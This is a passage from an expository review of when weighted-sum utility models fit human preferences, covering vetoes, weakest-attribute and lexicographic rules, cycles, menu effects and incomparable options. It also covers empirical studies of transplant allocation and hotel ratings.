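Errors in measuring the attributes can make a nonlinear rule look linear. Dawes and Mark Gold considered an outcome that is good only if both attributes pass a threshold. With perfect measurements, the boundary between good and bad outcomes is a right angle. As measurement error increases, the best boundary for predicting the outcome becomes a curve and eventually approaches a straight line.

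The same happens with the weaker-attribute rule. Suppose the recorded levels of A (9, 2) and B (4, 4) are only estimates, and the true levels vary around them with independent normal errors. The expected weaker attribute is the average of the two recorded levels minus half the expected gap between the true ones. When errors are large, that gap is nearly the same for every option, so options rank mostly by their averages. A's expected weaker attribute exceeds B's only once the errors' standard deviation passes about 4.1. That is very large on a ten-point scale, so the effect is more likely to matter for options whose attributes differ less.

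If noise in the outcome or the judgments is unrelated to the attributes, it reduces all the attributes' correlations with the outcome in the same proportion, so the best weights keep the same ratios but are harder to estimate.

### Rules that agree with a weighted sum

A much simpler rule can often make the same choices as a weighted sum. *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) measured how often this happens in 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, sport and economics. Each dataset had 12 to 601 objects with 3 to 21 attributes, and the task was to say which of two objects scored higher on some outcome. A fitted linear rule was right for 79% of pairs on average.

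Besides dominance, one source of agreement is cumulative dominance, which requires knowing only the order of the weights. With two attributes, where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the options on attribute $i$, the score difference is

$$w_1\Delta_1+w_2\Delta_2=(w_1-w_2)\Delta_1+w_2(\Delta_1+\Delta_2).$$

Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the first option's scores minus the second's on two attributes. If $w_1$ is the larger weight and neither $\Delta_1$ nor $\Delta_1+\Delta_2$ is negative, the first option's weighted sum is at least as high as the second's. For example, A (9, 2) scores 8 more than C (1, 9) on the first attribute and 7 less on the second. The running totals of those differences are 8 and 1, so anyone who chooses by weighted sum and gives the first attribute more weight prefers A.

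Weights can also be noncompensatory, meaning that each one is larger than all the later ones combined, as in 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the attributes are yes-or-no, the most important attribute on which two options differ then decides the choice. Şimşek calculated these averages across the datasets, first with the original attributes and then with each numerical attribute split into high and low:

| Share of pairs | Original attributes | High or low only |
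|---|---|---|
| Dominance, or no difference | 25% | 51% |
| Cumulative dominance, or no difference | 58% | 87% |
| The heaviest attribute that differs gives the same choice as the sum | 83% | 93% |

Only 17% of the linear rules fitted to the high-or-low data had noncompensatory weights, so such extreme weights explain little of the agreement in the last row. More often, the other attributes either favored the same option as the most heavily weighted attribute or partly cancelled each other out.

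On average, choosing by that single attribute was 93.5% as accurate as the linear rule with the original attributes and 97.6% as accurate with the simplified ones. A coin flip would be about 63% as accurate with the original attributes. These datasets record outcomes such as prices and survival, not preferences, so they show how similar the rules are but not which rule people use.

### Does a good fit show that people add?

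Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, proposed describing clinicians' judgments with weighted sums. "Paramorphic" means that the sum simulates the judgments, though the clinician may reach them by quite different steps. Hoffman considered a description adequate if it predicted the judgments well. After correction for inconsistency, Hoffman expected the correlation between the sum and the judgments to be close to 1 for a judge who adds and lower for one who looks at patterns. For judges who look at patterns, Hoffman suggested models that include products of attributes, so that the meaning of one test score can depend on another.

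The correlation is also high for many people who don't add up attributes. It is 0.87 for the weaker-attribute rule on the evenly spread square and 0.97 for the ellipse formula. If the attributes are yes-or-no, a weighted sum perfectly fits the choices of a person who decides by the most important attribute on which the options differ. Dawes valued linear models as decision aids but called them "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit data too easily.

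Experts often believe that they respond to patterns, but *Nonlinear Models of Clinical Judgment* notes that earlier studies found little or no nonlinearity in their judgments. The paper offers a method for estimating the nonlinearity that a group of judges share. Pooling their judgments is sensible because a nonlinear effect too small to detect in one person's noisy ratings may be detectable across many people.

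A weighted sum can be useful even if people don't choose by adding up weighted attributes, as long as the new options resemble the old ones and a few errors among similar candidates do little harm. Under those conditions, an office that wants to rank applicants as its staff would rank them does not have to know how the staff think. When critics objected that correlations ignore the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others, Dawes answered that most social choices involve picking the better options from a list, for which a good ranking is enough.

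### Conflicting attributes and unfamiliar options

The reply is weaker when the attributes conflict. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, points out that nobody needs help to reject dominated options, and that the remaining options tend to be good on one attribute and bad on another. In the running example, removing D (10, 10), which dominates the other three options, changes the correlation between the attributes from −0.14 to −0.93.

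McClelland found the same correlation of −0.93 in a simulation of 5,000 undominated options along a quarter circle. If someone's true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights explain only 12% of the variance in that person's scores for these options. With more attributes, the correlations can't all be this negative, but their average tends to be close to the lowest possible. For example, when a Massachusetts school board divided a fixed budget among four subjects, the average correlation was −0.33.

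A low correlation does not always mean a bad choice. On the quarter circle, the best option for the person with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 is worth 0.79. Choosing with equal weights gives an option worth 0.71, a loss of 10%, and reversing the weights loses 40%. But any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 for the smaller weight keeps at least 95% of the value, so the maximum is still fairly flat around the right weights. McClelland suggests that asking people to rank the attributes by importance may be enough for most decisions.

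Dawes and McClelland drew opposite lessons from the same case. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, but opponents feared it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate 80 bullets, then used equal weights because the policymakers couldn't agree on any. The city adopted the bullet this method selected, which stopped attackers more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to cause injury. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights.

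McClelland calculated that only three of the 80 bullets could rank first, whatever the weights. On scales from 0 to 1 for stopping power and avoiding injury, they scored (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0). Equal weights rank the second highest, but someone who gives stopping power a weight of 0.7 would value it at 0.45 and the third at 0.70. Equal weights were good enough to improve on the bullet in use, but they could not settle the disagreement about how to trade stopping power against injury.

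A model can also fail when the options change. Suppose attributes $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of 0.9 across the options a person has compared. If the person's true utility is $X+2Y$ but an analyst fits $2X+Y$, the fitted model will order 95% of the pairs correctly. If the correlation is −0.9 in the next set of options, the same model will order only 38% of pairs correctly, even though the person's preferences are exactly linear and haven't changed.

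The form of the model can cause a similar failure. When D is available, any positive weights correctly predict the first choice of the person who judges options by their weaker attribute. Without D, that person chooses B, and no positive weights predict that choice.

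## Preference patterns that a weighted sum cannot follow

A person who ranks four options in the order D (10, 10), B (4, 4), A (9, 2), C (1, 9) may be judging each one by its lower attribute score. Someone who places any option with a score below 3 after the others, and otherwise ranks by total, would give the same order. A and C fail the cut-off, so D and B come first, and A's total of 11 puts it above C's 10. No weighted sum reproduces this ranking. To tell the two rules apart, an analyst has to see which comparisons the sum gets wrong over a wider range of options.

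A different utility function can fit some of these patterns. Vetoes, weakest-attribute judgments and diminishing returns all produce rankings, and every ranking of finitely many options has a utility function that fits it, even if no weighted sum of the raw attributes does. No utility function can fit cycles, choices that depend on the menu or refusals to compare, because they don't produce a single complete ranking.

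### Thresholds and vetoes

For the person with the cut-off at 3, an equal-weight sum orders a pair correctly if both options pass or both fail. It goes wrong only when one option passes and the other fails with a higher total, and the gap between the totals can be large. For example, the person picks (3, 3), which totals 6, over (10, 2), which totals 12. Slightly wrong weights mostly cause errors between options with similar scores, so a veto is a more likely explanation when the errors occur at large score gaps and all involve a low level of some attribute.

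Adding one yes-or-no feature, "fails the cut-off", lets the model represent the veto. On a scale from 0 to 10, a failing option's total can exceed a passing option's by just under 7 points, so a penalty of 7 is enough. The analyst must also find the cut-off, usually by trying several values. A choice between (4, 9) and (5, 5) shows whether a person is using the veto or the weakest-attribute rule. Both options pass the cut-off, so a person using the veto picks (4, 9), which has the higher total, while a person using the weakest-attribute rule picks (5, 5).

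### Weakest attributes and products

Economists call the weakest-attribute rule Leontief utility. Cobb-Douglas utility raises each attribute to some power and multiplies the results. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, place it between linear and Leontief utility in how much one attribute can make up for another.

If options with two attributes are spread evenly over a square, an equal-weight sum misorders 1/6 of pairs for a person who judges each option by its weaker attribute. In every error, the sum ranks a lopsided option, which has both the highest and the lowest of the pair's four attribute levels, above a balanced one. The sum favors the lopsided option in half of the pairs that contain one, while this person always rejects it. A person who multiplies the two attributes rejects it in only three-quarters of those pairs, so the sum makes this error half as often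 for them, in 1/12 of all pairs.

Four options may be too few to show that a person ranks options by the product of their two attributes. The products for D, A, B and C are 100, 18, 16 and 9, and a weighted sum with any weight above 0.625 on the first attribute gives the same order. But adding 10 to the first attribute of both B and C turns them into (14, 4) and (11, 9), with products of 56 and 99, so the person now prefers C to B. A weighted sum can't reverse this preference, because both options' scores rise by the same amount.

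As before, taking logarithms turns a product (Cobb-Douglas preferences) into a weighted sum, and the smaller of the two attributes can serve as a feature for the weakest-attribute rule (Leontief preferences). An analyst who knows neither form can fit a function constrained only to never fall when an attribute rises. Kitch and Shah do this with a penalty for departing from a linear function, and set the size of the penalty using held-out ratings. In their simulations, with two attributes scored from 1 to 5, the error of linear regression on both kinds of preferences stopped falling at around 400 ratings. For Leontief preferences, linear regression's error was 1.2 times that of their method at 50 ratings and over 13 times at 1,000.

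This flexibility requires a lot of data when there are many attributes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper bound on the method's error shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ ratings and $d$ attributes. Halving this bound takes four times as many ratings with two attributes and 64 times as many with six.

The fitted weights can also be misleading. Suppose a person gives an option 1 point if it has both of two yes-or-no attributes and 0 otherwise. A least-squares fit of $a_1x_1+a_2x_2$ gives

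$$\frac{a_1}{a_2}=\frac{\text{number of options with only the second attribute}}{\text{number of options with only the first attribute}}.$$

When a person treats two attributes exactly alike, but three times as many options have only the first as have only the second, the fitted weighted sum gives the second three times the weight of the first. Kitch and Shah prove that such a fit can even reverse the attributes' order of importance.

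### Diminishing returns

If extra units of an attribute matter less the more of it there already is, an exchange rate that fits low levels will be wrong at high ones. Suppose a person scores options by $4\sqrt{x_1}+x_2$. Going from 1 to 4 on the first attribute adds 4 points, so the person prefers (4, 2) to (1, 5). Going from 4 to 7 adds only 2.6 points, so the person prefers (4, 5) to (7, 2). Both choices trade three units of one attribute for three of the other, so no weighted sum can reproduce both preferences.

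If the value of the first attribute grows with the square root of its level $x_1$, a weighted sum underweights differences in that attribute when both options have low levels of it and overweights them when both have high levels. Replacing $x_1$ with its square root removes these errors without adding a weight. If the analyst doesn't know the curve, adding a second feature that counts only the units above some level allows the slope to change there, which may be enough.

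### Strict priority

A person who uses a lexicographic rule compares options on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only to break ties. If the first attribute has priority, the order is D, A, B, C, which a weighted sum can reproduce. Weights that differ enough can reproduce strict priority on any finite set of options. If both attributes take whole values from 1 to 10, the smallest gain on the first is 1 and the largest loss on the second is 9, so with weights of 10 and 1, any gain on the first outweighs any loss on the second. For three attributes, weights of 100, 10 and 1 work.

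The form of the model therefore doesn't need to change, but a fitting method that favours moderate weights may still fail. Its errors will be in pairs such as (5, 1) and (4, 10), where a small gain on the first attribute comes with a large loss on the second. Another sign of strict priority is that the ratio of weights keeps growing as the analyst adds pairs with smaller gaps on the first attribute. On a continuous scale, no utility function, linear or not, can represent strict priority. Each level of the first attribute would need its own interval of scores, and the number line doesn't have room for that many separate intervals.

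*Measurements of Rationality* describes 26 choices designed to distinguish people who follow a strict priority among attributes, people who use a weighted sum, and people who want an acceptable level of everything. One choice is between options that score 90:20:40 and 50:50:50 on three attributes. Someone who gives the first attribute priority takes the first option, and someone who wants an acceptable level of everything takes the second. Someone using a weighted sum could choose either, depending on the weights. But the design includes all six arrangements of 90, 20 and 40, which together average 50 on each attribute. No weights can put 50:50:50 above all six, so a person who picks it every time isn't using a weighted sum.

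### Rankings that no additive utility fits

Curving each attribute separately doesn't fix every ranking in which more is better. Kitch and Shah build their strongest examples from small tables such as this one, which gives a person's scores, in tenths, for nine options:

| First attribute | Second attribute at 1 | Second attribute at 2 | Second attribute at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
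| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Suppose an additive utility gives level $i$ of the first attribute a value $a_i$ and level $j$ of the second a value $b_j$. A person ranks (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 2) in increasing order. The first and last options differ by $a_2-a_1$ and the middle two by $a_3-a_2$, so $a_2-a_1$ must be larger than $a_3-a_2$. The same person ranks (2, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 2) in increasing order. Now the first and last options differ by $a_3-a_2$ and the middle two by $a_2-a_1$, so $a_3-a_2$ must be larger than $a_2-a_1$. No values of $a_i$ and $b_j$ can satisfy both conditions.

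On a scale with hundreds of levels, one such contradiction would affect a negligible share of pairs, so Kitch and Shah repeat it throughout the scale. They divide each attribute's $m$ levels into thirds, which makes nine blocks of options, and give each block the corresponding score from the table. They then add tiny differences to the scores so that no two options tie. The grid splits into $m^2/9$ sets of nine options, with one option from each block, and every set contains the contradiction. Any additive utility makes at least one error, or two ties that each count as half an error, within every set and between every two sets. These errors make up at least about 1/81 of all pairs, however many levels the scale has.

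Kitch and Shah present a table of 16 options for which even models that include products of the attributes predict scores poorly. They prove that the best such model's average squared error stays above a fixed constant. A similar construction works for more than two attributes.

Kitch and Shah correctly say that these errors are as bad as random guessing up to a constant factor, but the constants are large. Guessing gets half of all pairs wrong, about 40 times the guaranteed 1.2%. Additive utilities also do much better than guessing in this example. If the three levels are worth 0, 3 and 4 on the first attribute and 0, 2 and 5.5 on the second, the sum orders 35 of the 36 pairs in the table correctly, reversing only (2, 3) and (3, 2). On the full grid, an additive utility with these values and small steps inside each block misorders about 2.5% of pairs. Even a linear utility can get 34 of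 the 36 pairs right. The guarantee for predicted scores is also small, with a typical error of at least 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the number of levels is a multiple of four.

The theorems prove that such preferences exist, and that neither more data nor a finer scale would remove the error. Kitch and Shah chose these preferences to make additive models fail, so only data from people can show how common they are.

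### Attention that shifts between pairs

People may look at different attributes depending on which options they are comparing. In *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, Bower and Balzano (2020) adapt the linear Bradley-Terry model to this by counting only the attributes that stand out in each pair. They mainly propose that these are a fixed number of attributes with the highest variance, which for two options means the largest differences. They want to recover the ranking a person would give if they could rank every option at once, using all the attributes.

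Suppose a person's true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the full ranking is D, A, B, C. When comparing two options, however, the person notices only the attribute with the larger gap. B and C differ by 3 on the first attribute and 5 on the second, so the person picks C. The other five choices match the full ranking, and the answers give the order D, A, C, B. Equal weights fit these answers perfectly. With two attributes this always happens, because the larger gap also decides which option has the higher total. A weighted sum can therefore have a concordance of 1 with the wrong weights. To detect this, an analyst could ask for a few rankings of the whole list and check whether they imply the same weights as the pairwise choices.

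With three attributes, preferences can form a cycle when a person attends to different attributes in different pairs. Suppose someone compares X (6, 7, 2), Y (3, 8, 4) and Z (5, 5, 5) two at a time and always decides by the attribute with the largest gap. They choose X over Y on the first attribute, Y over Z on the second, and Z over X on the third. The salient-feature model can fit these choices with no more weights than a linear Bradley-Terry model, but the analyst must know in advance which attributes stand out in each pair.

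Bower and Balzano give an example with three voting districts. People judged A more compact than B in 100% of comparisons, B more compact than C in 67%, and A more compact than C in 70%. If choice probabilities rose with the difference in a single score, the last figure would have to be at least as high as the other two. But Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that pooled answers can break this condition merely because people differ, which could have happened here. If 67% of people rank the districts A, B, C, 3% rank them A, C, B and 30% rank them C, A, B, their pooled answers produce all three percentages without anyone's attention shifting.

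### Effects of the menu

Adding an option can also change how people choose between the existing ones. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, imagine that 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding the same London trip without coffee then raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. If everyone picked the option with the highest score on a fixed utility function, a new option could lower the share choosing London with coffee but never raise it.

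Adding an option can also reverse a person's preference between two others when the options have two numerical attributes. A person might choose A (9, 2) over B (4, 4), but choose B when the menu also includes (4, 3). B dominates the new option and A doesn't, which may make B look better. A study that shows only two options at a time can't detect this effect. It leads to errors when an analyst uses weights from one kind of menu to predict choices from another.

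One remedy is Tomlinson and Benson's linear context logit, which replaces the fixed weights $w$ with $w+A\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the average of the options on the menu and $A$ is a matrix learned from the data. The matrix adds four parameters to the model when there are two attributes and 441 when there are 21. De Peuter and colleagues compared several models on four sets of human choices. The linear context logit fitted all four sets better than a linear Bradley-Terry model did, but the salient-feature model fitted none of them better.

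A better fit is not always evidence of a menu effect, though. In one of the four sets, people only compared pairs of districts. With two options, $\bar x=(x+y)/2$, and if $A$ is symmetric the difference in scores becomes

$$w\cdot(x-y)+\tfrac12\left(x^{\top}Ax-y^{\top}Ay\right).$$

This is the difference between two values of an ordinary quadratic utility function, so in pairwise data the "context" may just be curvature or an interaction between attributes.

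De Peuter and colleagues also adapt a psychological model in which a person has a stable utility function but gets only noisy impressions of each option's utility and of which option is better on each attribute. The person picks the option with the highest expected utility based on these impressions. Seeing that B clearly beats (4, 3) is slight evidence that B is good. In this model, a utility function still describes what the person wants, but no utility function can predict their choices by itself.

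### Cycles

Suppose a person thinks the first attribute matters more but ignores differences of five or less on it. A and B differ by five on the first attribute, so the person goes by the second attribute and picks B. B and C differ by three, so the person again goes by the second attribute and picks C. But A and C differ by eight, so the person goes by the first attribute and picks A. Any utility function must get at least one of these three comparisons wrong. An analyst can recognise this pattern when the person gives the same answers every time but very flexible utility functions do no better than a weighted sum.

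Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used a rule like this to design gambles that might produce cycles. Over five gambles, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. The chances appeared only as sectors of a disc, so small differences were hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize between neighboring gambles in the series, and the better odds between gambles far apart. In a short preliminary session, 8 of 18 students showed this tendency. Those eight then made every comparison 20 times over five weeks. Six of them had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky judged five of these results statistically significant.

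In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't mean that the person ever had cyclic preferences. They imagine an academic who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always prefers the nearest meeting place. The rankings on the three days are ABC, BCA and CAB, so the academic picks A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time and C over A two-thirds of the time. If a person's ranking varies but is transitive at every moment, the choice probabilities must satisfy

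$$P_{xy}+P_{yz}-P_{xz}\le 1.$$

The academic's choices give exactly 1. Choices that followed the same cycle every time would give 2, so the condition still rules out strong cycles.

When Regenwetter and colleagues tested this condition on Tversky's eight participants, only one violated it significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students, without preselecting them, and added two sets of gambles. One student violated the condition significantly, in two of the three sets. Regenwetter and colleagues also criticise studies that force people to choose, because an indifferent person may then produce cycles by accident.

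Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications with models that allow cycles. A model that predicts cycles in majority choices fitted both well and best for two-thirds of the participants for whom these models made predictions. They also cite a later analysis, co-written by Davis-Stober, that found strong evidence against varying transitive rankings for three of Tversky's eight participants.

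The two sides disagree less than it may seem, because Tversky asked whether one can produce reliable cycles, not whether preferences are usually transitive. The evidence suggests that some people cycle when the options encourage it. Cycles otherwise appear to be uncommon. Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the cycles that a related rule predicts, and *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) found no cycles within any group of choices for 69 of 76 participants.

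The number of cycles in a person's preferences is a poor measure of how badly a utility function will fit them. Regenwetter and colleagues describe someone who compares the whole numbers from 0 to 101 and prefers the larger of any two, except that they prefer 0 over 101. That single reversal creates 100 cycles, but a utility function can still order 5,150 of the 5,151 pairs correctly.

To fit cycles, a model has to compare options attribute by attribute. Tversky's additive difference model applies a function to the difference between two options on each attribute, adds the results, $\phi_1(x_1-y_1)+\phi_2(x_2-y_2)$, and picks $x$ if the total is positive. If both functions are straight lines through zero, the model makes the same choices as a weighted sum. If they are curved, or equal zero for small differences, the model can produce cycles. But such a model may not identify a best option,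 since every option on a list may lose to another.

### Pairs that people decline to rank

A person may also have no preference between two options without regarding them as equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a utility function can't represent values that a person considers incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. A utility function either gives one option a higher score or gives both the same score.

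An analyst can tell a tie from a refusal to compare by improving one option slightly. Suppose a person can't choose between A (9, 2) and C (1, 9). If the two are equally good, (9, 2.5) should be better than C. If the person prefers (9, 2.5) to A but still can't choose between it and C, then A and C are not tied. Forced choices hide this because the person has to pick one. Their answers may then vary between occasions even for pairs whose weighted sums are far apart, whereas a linear Bradley-Terry model predicts inconsistency mainly between options with similar scores.

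Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list utilities made of several numbers, or of intervals, among the possible repairs. The simplest version uses two weighted sums and ranks a pair only if both sums give the same order. For example, one sum might put 0.4 of the weight on the first attribute and the other 0.7. Both rank D first and A above B, but they give opposite orders for A and C and for B and C, so the model leaves those two pairs unranked.

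Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice*, simulate another rule that leaves some pairs unranked. It puts option $v$ above option $u$ if

$$\max_i(v_i-u_i)+M\min_i(v_i-u_i)>0.$$

When $v$ is better on some attributes and worse on others, its largest gain must be more than $M$ times its largest loss. With $M=1.5$, A ranks above B, because a gain of 5 is more than 1.5 times a loss of 2. C also ranks above B, with a gain of 5 and a loss of 3. But A and C differ by 8 on one attribute and 7 on the other, so neither ranks above the other. An equal-weight sum agrees with every ranking that the rule gives for A, B, C and D, and also ranks A above C. (If $M$ is below 1, the rule can put each of two options above the other, so it no longer describes a strict preference.)

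Dubey and colleagues compared this rule, with $M=1.5$, to a weighted sum on 5,000 random pairs of options with three attributes. They report that the two disagreed on 86.5% of pairs, and that the rule gave 1,928 strict preferences and the sum gave 2,519. A weighted sum ranks almost every pair, so 2,519 appears to count only the pairs in which $v$ ranks above $u$. If the attributes are independent and uniform, the rule should put $v$ above $u$ in 38.55% of pairs, or about 1,927 of 5,000, which is almost exactly the reported 1,928. It should put $u$ above $v$ equally often, which leaves about 23% of pairs unranked.

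Unranked pairs can therefore account for only about 23 of the 86.5 percentage points. Opposite rankings can't account for all the rest. One option dominates the other in a quarter of such pairs, and the rule ranks those pairs the same way as a sum with any positive weights, so total disagreement can't exceed 75%. With equal weights, it should be only about 24%, nearly all of it from unranked pairs. The rule and the sum then give opposite rankings only if an option's one gain is more than 1.5 times each of its two losses but smaller than the two losses combined, which happens in about 1.3% of pairs.

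The reported figure may come from comparing results for opposite questions. The results differ for about 87% of pairs when the rule is used to test whether $v$ is better and an equal-weight sum is used to test whether $u$ is better, but for about 13% when both are used to test the same question.

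## What studies of human judgments have found

Preferences that a weighted sum cannot represent are easy to construct, but it is harder to find out how often people have them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare linear utilities with other models on judgments about transplants, hotels, scientific papers and public budgets. Their results are hard to compare because they measure fit in different ways. Some report how many held-out comparisons a model gets right, some report the error in predicted ratings, and one reports how many people gave answers that all fit a model.

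### Choosing who gets a kidney

In 2025 Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about which of two patients should get a donor kidney. Kitch and Shah report that ten of the 20 used thresholds or other nonlinear transformations. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) gives examples: some people cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, and others counted the attributes that favoured each patient and chose the patient with more.

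Cousins and colleagues then used data from two earlier experiments to test whether a model built around such habits predicts choices better. In the first, 15 people chose between patients who differed in their number of dependants, the years of life a transplant would add, their alcoholic drinks per day and the crimes they had committed. In the second, 40 people compared patients on elderly dependants, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant and obesity. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, training it on a random 70% of that person's comparisons and testing it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times.

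Their own model passes each attribute through a curve that may bend or jump but never switches between rising and falling. It then adds up the results for each patient and converts the difference between the two totals into a probability that one patient is chosen over the other. This is a Bradley-Terry model with an additive utility, except that the level of one attribute may change the curves of the others. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

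| Model | First experiment | Second experiment | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-step model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Additive model with free curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-step model gained nothing in the first experiment and about one percentage point in the second, where the standard deviations were 5 points. Most of the flexible methods did worse than the linear ones. The additive model with free curves can represent everything a logistic regression can, but it lost three points in one experiment and five in the other, presumably because there were too few answers from each person to estimate the curves well. Requiring each curve to only rise or only fall appears to avoid most of that loss.

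(The paper also lists a "Bradley-Terry" model, with 90% and 78%. With a linear utility, that model is itself a logistic regression, so the 11-point gap in the second experiment probably comes from how the researchers set it up.)

The main results include neither a noise ceiling nor a random-weight baseline. For evenly spread options, two random weighted sums with positive weights agree on roughly 70% to 80% of pairs, so 90% is probably well above what arbitrary weights would achieve. The participants' own inconsistency could account for all of the other 10%, so it is less clear how much the linear model misses.

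For the last column of the table, Cousins and colleagues simulated five people who each answered 1,000 comparisons using rules from the interviews, such as thresholds. The two-step model beat the logistic regression by four points. So the method can detect these rules, at least when it has far more answers than most real participants would have the patience to give.

The linear model did better than one might expect even for a simulated person whose rule for choosing between two patients had no part that was linear in the raw attributes. This person gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one to each patient with dependants and one to each who has waited more than six years. The person then adds random noise with a standard deviation of one point to the difference in scores and picks the patient who is ahead. Logistic regression, the linear model, predicted 74% of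 these choices, and the two-step model predicted 76%. If half of the patients had dependants and half had waited more than six years, the noise alone would limit any model's expected accuracy to 80%. On that assumption, the linear model loses at most six percentage points by having the wrong form.

The main argument for the two-step model is that its curves are informative. For one real participant, they suggest that the first dependant matters much more than the second, and that years of life gained matter only if the patient has no dependants. A logistic regression can't show either pattern. But the two-step model predicted 78% of this person's choices and the logistic regression 76%, and the accuracy of each varied by four or five points, so the two-point difference is weak evidence that the participant thinks this way.

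### Trade-offs in heart transplantation

In their heart-transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems instead of individual patients. Each option was a profile of six outcomes: years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a heart within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel. The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, chose the better of two profiles or answered "too close to call".

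The questions depended on earlier answers. In the first phase, of up to 30 questions, each answer ruled out some of the possible weights, and the program tried to choose a next question that would split the rest down the middle. In the second phase, the program kept a long list of profiles, asked the person to sort small random samples of them, and removed any profile that could no longer be the favourite. The researchers scaled the profiles so that the squares of each profile's six outcomes added up to one. Under a linear utility, the favourite among such profiles has its outcomes in the same proportions as the person's weights, so finding the favourite reveals the weights.

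After about 40 such questions, each participant answered ten random ones as a test. The fitted utilities predicted 75.8% of the answers. A weighted sum can almost never predict the answer "too close to call", and without those answers the figure was 80.0%. An earlier version of the paper, with 22 participants, reported 82.7%.

These figures look worse than the 90% in the kidney experiments, but the questions were harder. Every profile's squares have the same total, so a profile that is better on one outcome must be worse on another. This means there are no easy pairs, in which one option dominates the other, to raise the score.

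Zilberstein and colleagues give no random-weight baseline, but one can be estimated from the average weights in the earlier version, which were 0.39 for years of life gained, 0.30 for survival on the waiting list, 0.13 for transplants within a year, and 0.05 to 0.07 for each of the rest. If a person has exactly these weights and the profiles are spread evenly over all the possible ones, random positive weights would order only about 55% of pairs correctly, and equal weights about 62%. The fitted weights therefore contain a good deal of information about the person, unlike in problems where almost any weights would predict well.

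The earlier version also reported an accuracy of 94.8% when pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.1 are all counted as correct. Under the same assumption about the profiles, roughly half of all pairs fall within that margin, so random guessing would score about 75%. By this estimate, the linear utilities got about a quarter of the close pairs wrong and a tenth of the others. Either ordinary inconsistency or slightly nonlinear preferences would produce that pattern.

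Thirteen participants also explained their choices in writing. The researchers gave language models the answers and explanations, and in some versions the fitted weights, and asked them to predict the ten test answers. If people followed rules that a weighted sum can't represent and described them accurately, the explanations should have improved the predictions. The best of these methods correctly predicted 79.2% of the answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sums alone.

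With 13 people and ten questions each, that is a difference of four answers out of 130. This is too small to show that weighted sums are better, but there is no sign that the explanations added anything. The weighted sums may have already captured what the explanations described, or the language models may have made poor use of the explanations. The study doesn't compare the weighted sums with curved utilities fitted to the same answers, and its questions were chosen on the assumption that preferences are linear. It is therefore better evidence that linear utilities are useful here than that they have the right form.

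### Hotel ratings

Sample size is not a problem in the hotel data, which Kitch and Shah took from Tripadvisor. Travellers gave one to five stars each for value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service, sleep quality and the stay overall. Kitch and Shah predicted the overall rating from the other six, using 80% of the reviews for training and 20% for testing. They compared a linear regression with non-negative weights to their own flexible method, whose predictions also never fall when a rating rises.

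They also estimated how much of the error any such function could remove. To do this, they fitted the most flexible function of this kind directly to the test ratings and treated whatever error remained as noise. The rest of a model's error is its reducible error. All the figures are in squared stars:

| Reviews | Number | Linear: total error | Flexible: total error | Linear: reducible | Flexible: reducible |
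|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All travellers, 2019 | 332,349 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Business trips | 197,031 | 0.209 | 0.192 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Couples | 302,894 | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Families | 371,185 | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

For all travellers, the flexible method removed 69% of the reducible error but only about 11% of the total error, lowering the typical error from 0.49 stars to 0.47. About five-sixths of the linear model's error is noise, so even a perfect function of the six ratings could not have done much better.

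(A function fitted to the test ratings absorbs some of their noise, which makes both reducible errors look too large. The true reduction is therefore probably more than 69%.)

This improvement can be translated into concordance only roughly. If overall ratings were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one star, it would raise the share of correctly ordered pairs by about one percentage point. Real star ratings have many ties and are far from normal, but the gain would have to be much larger to change most rankings of hotels.

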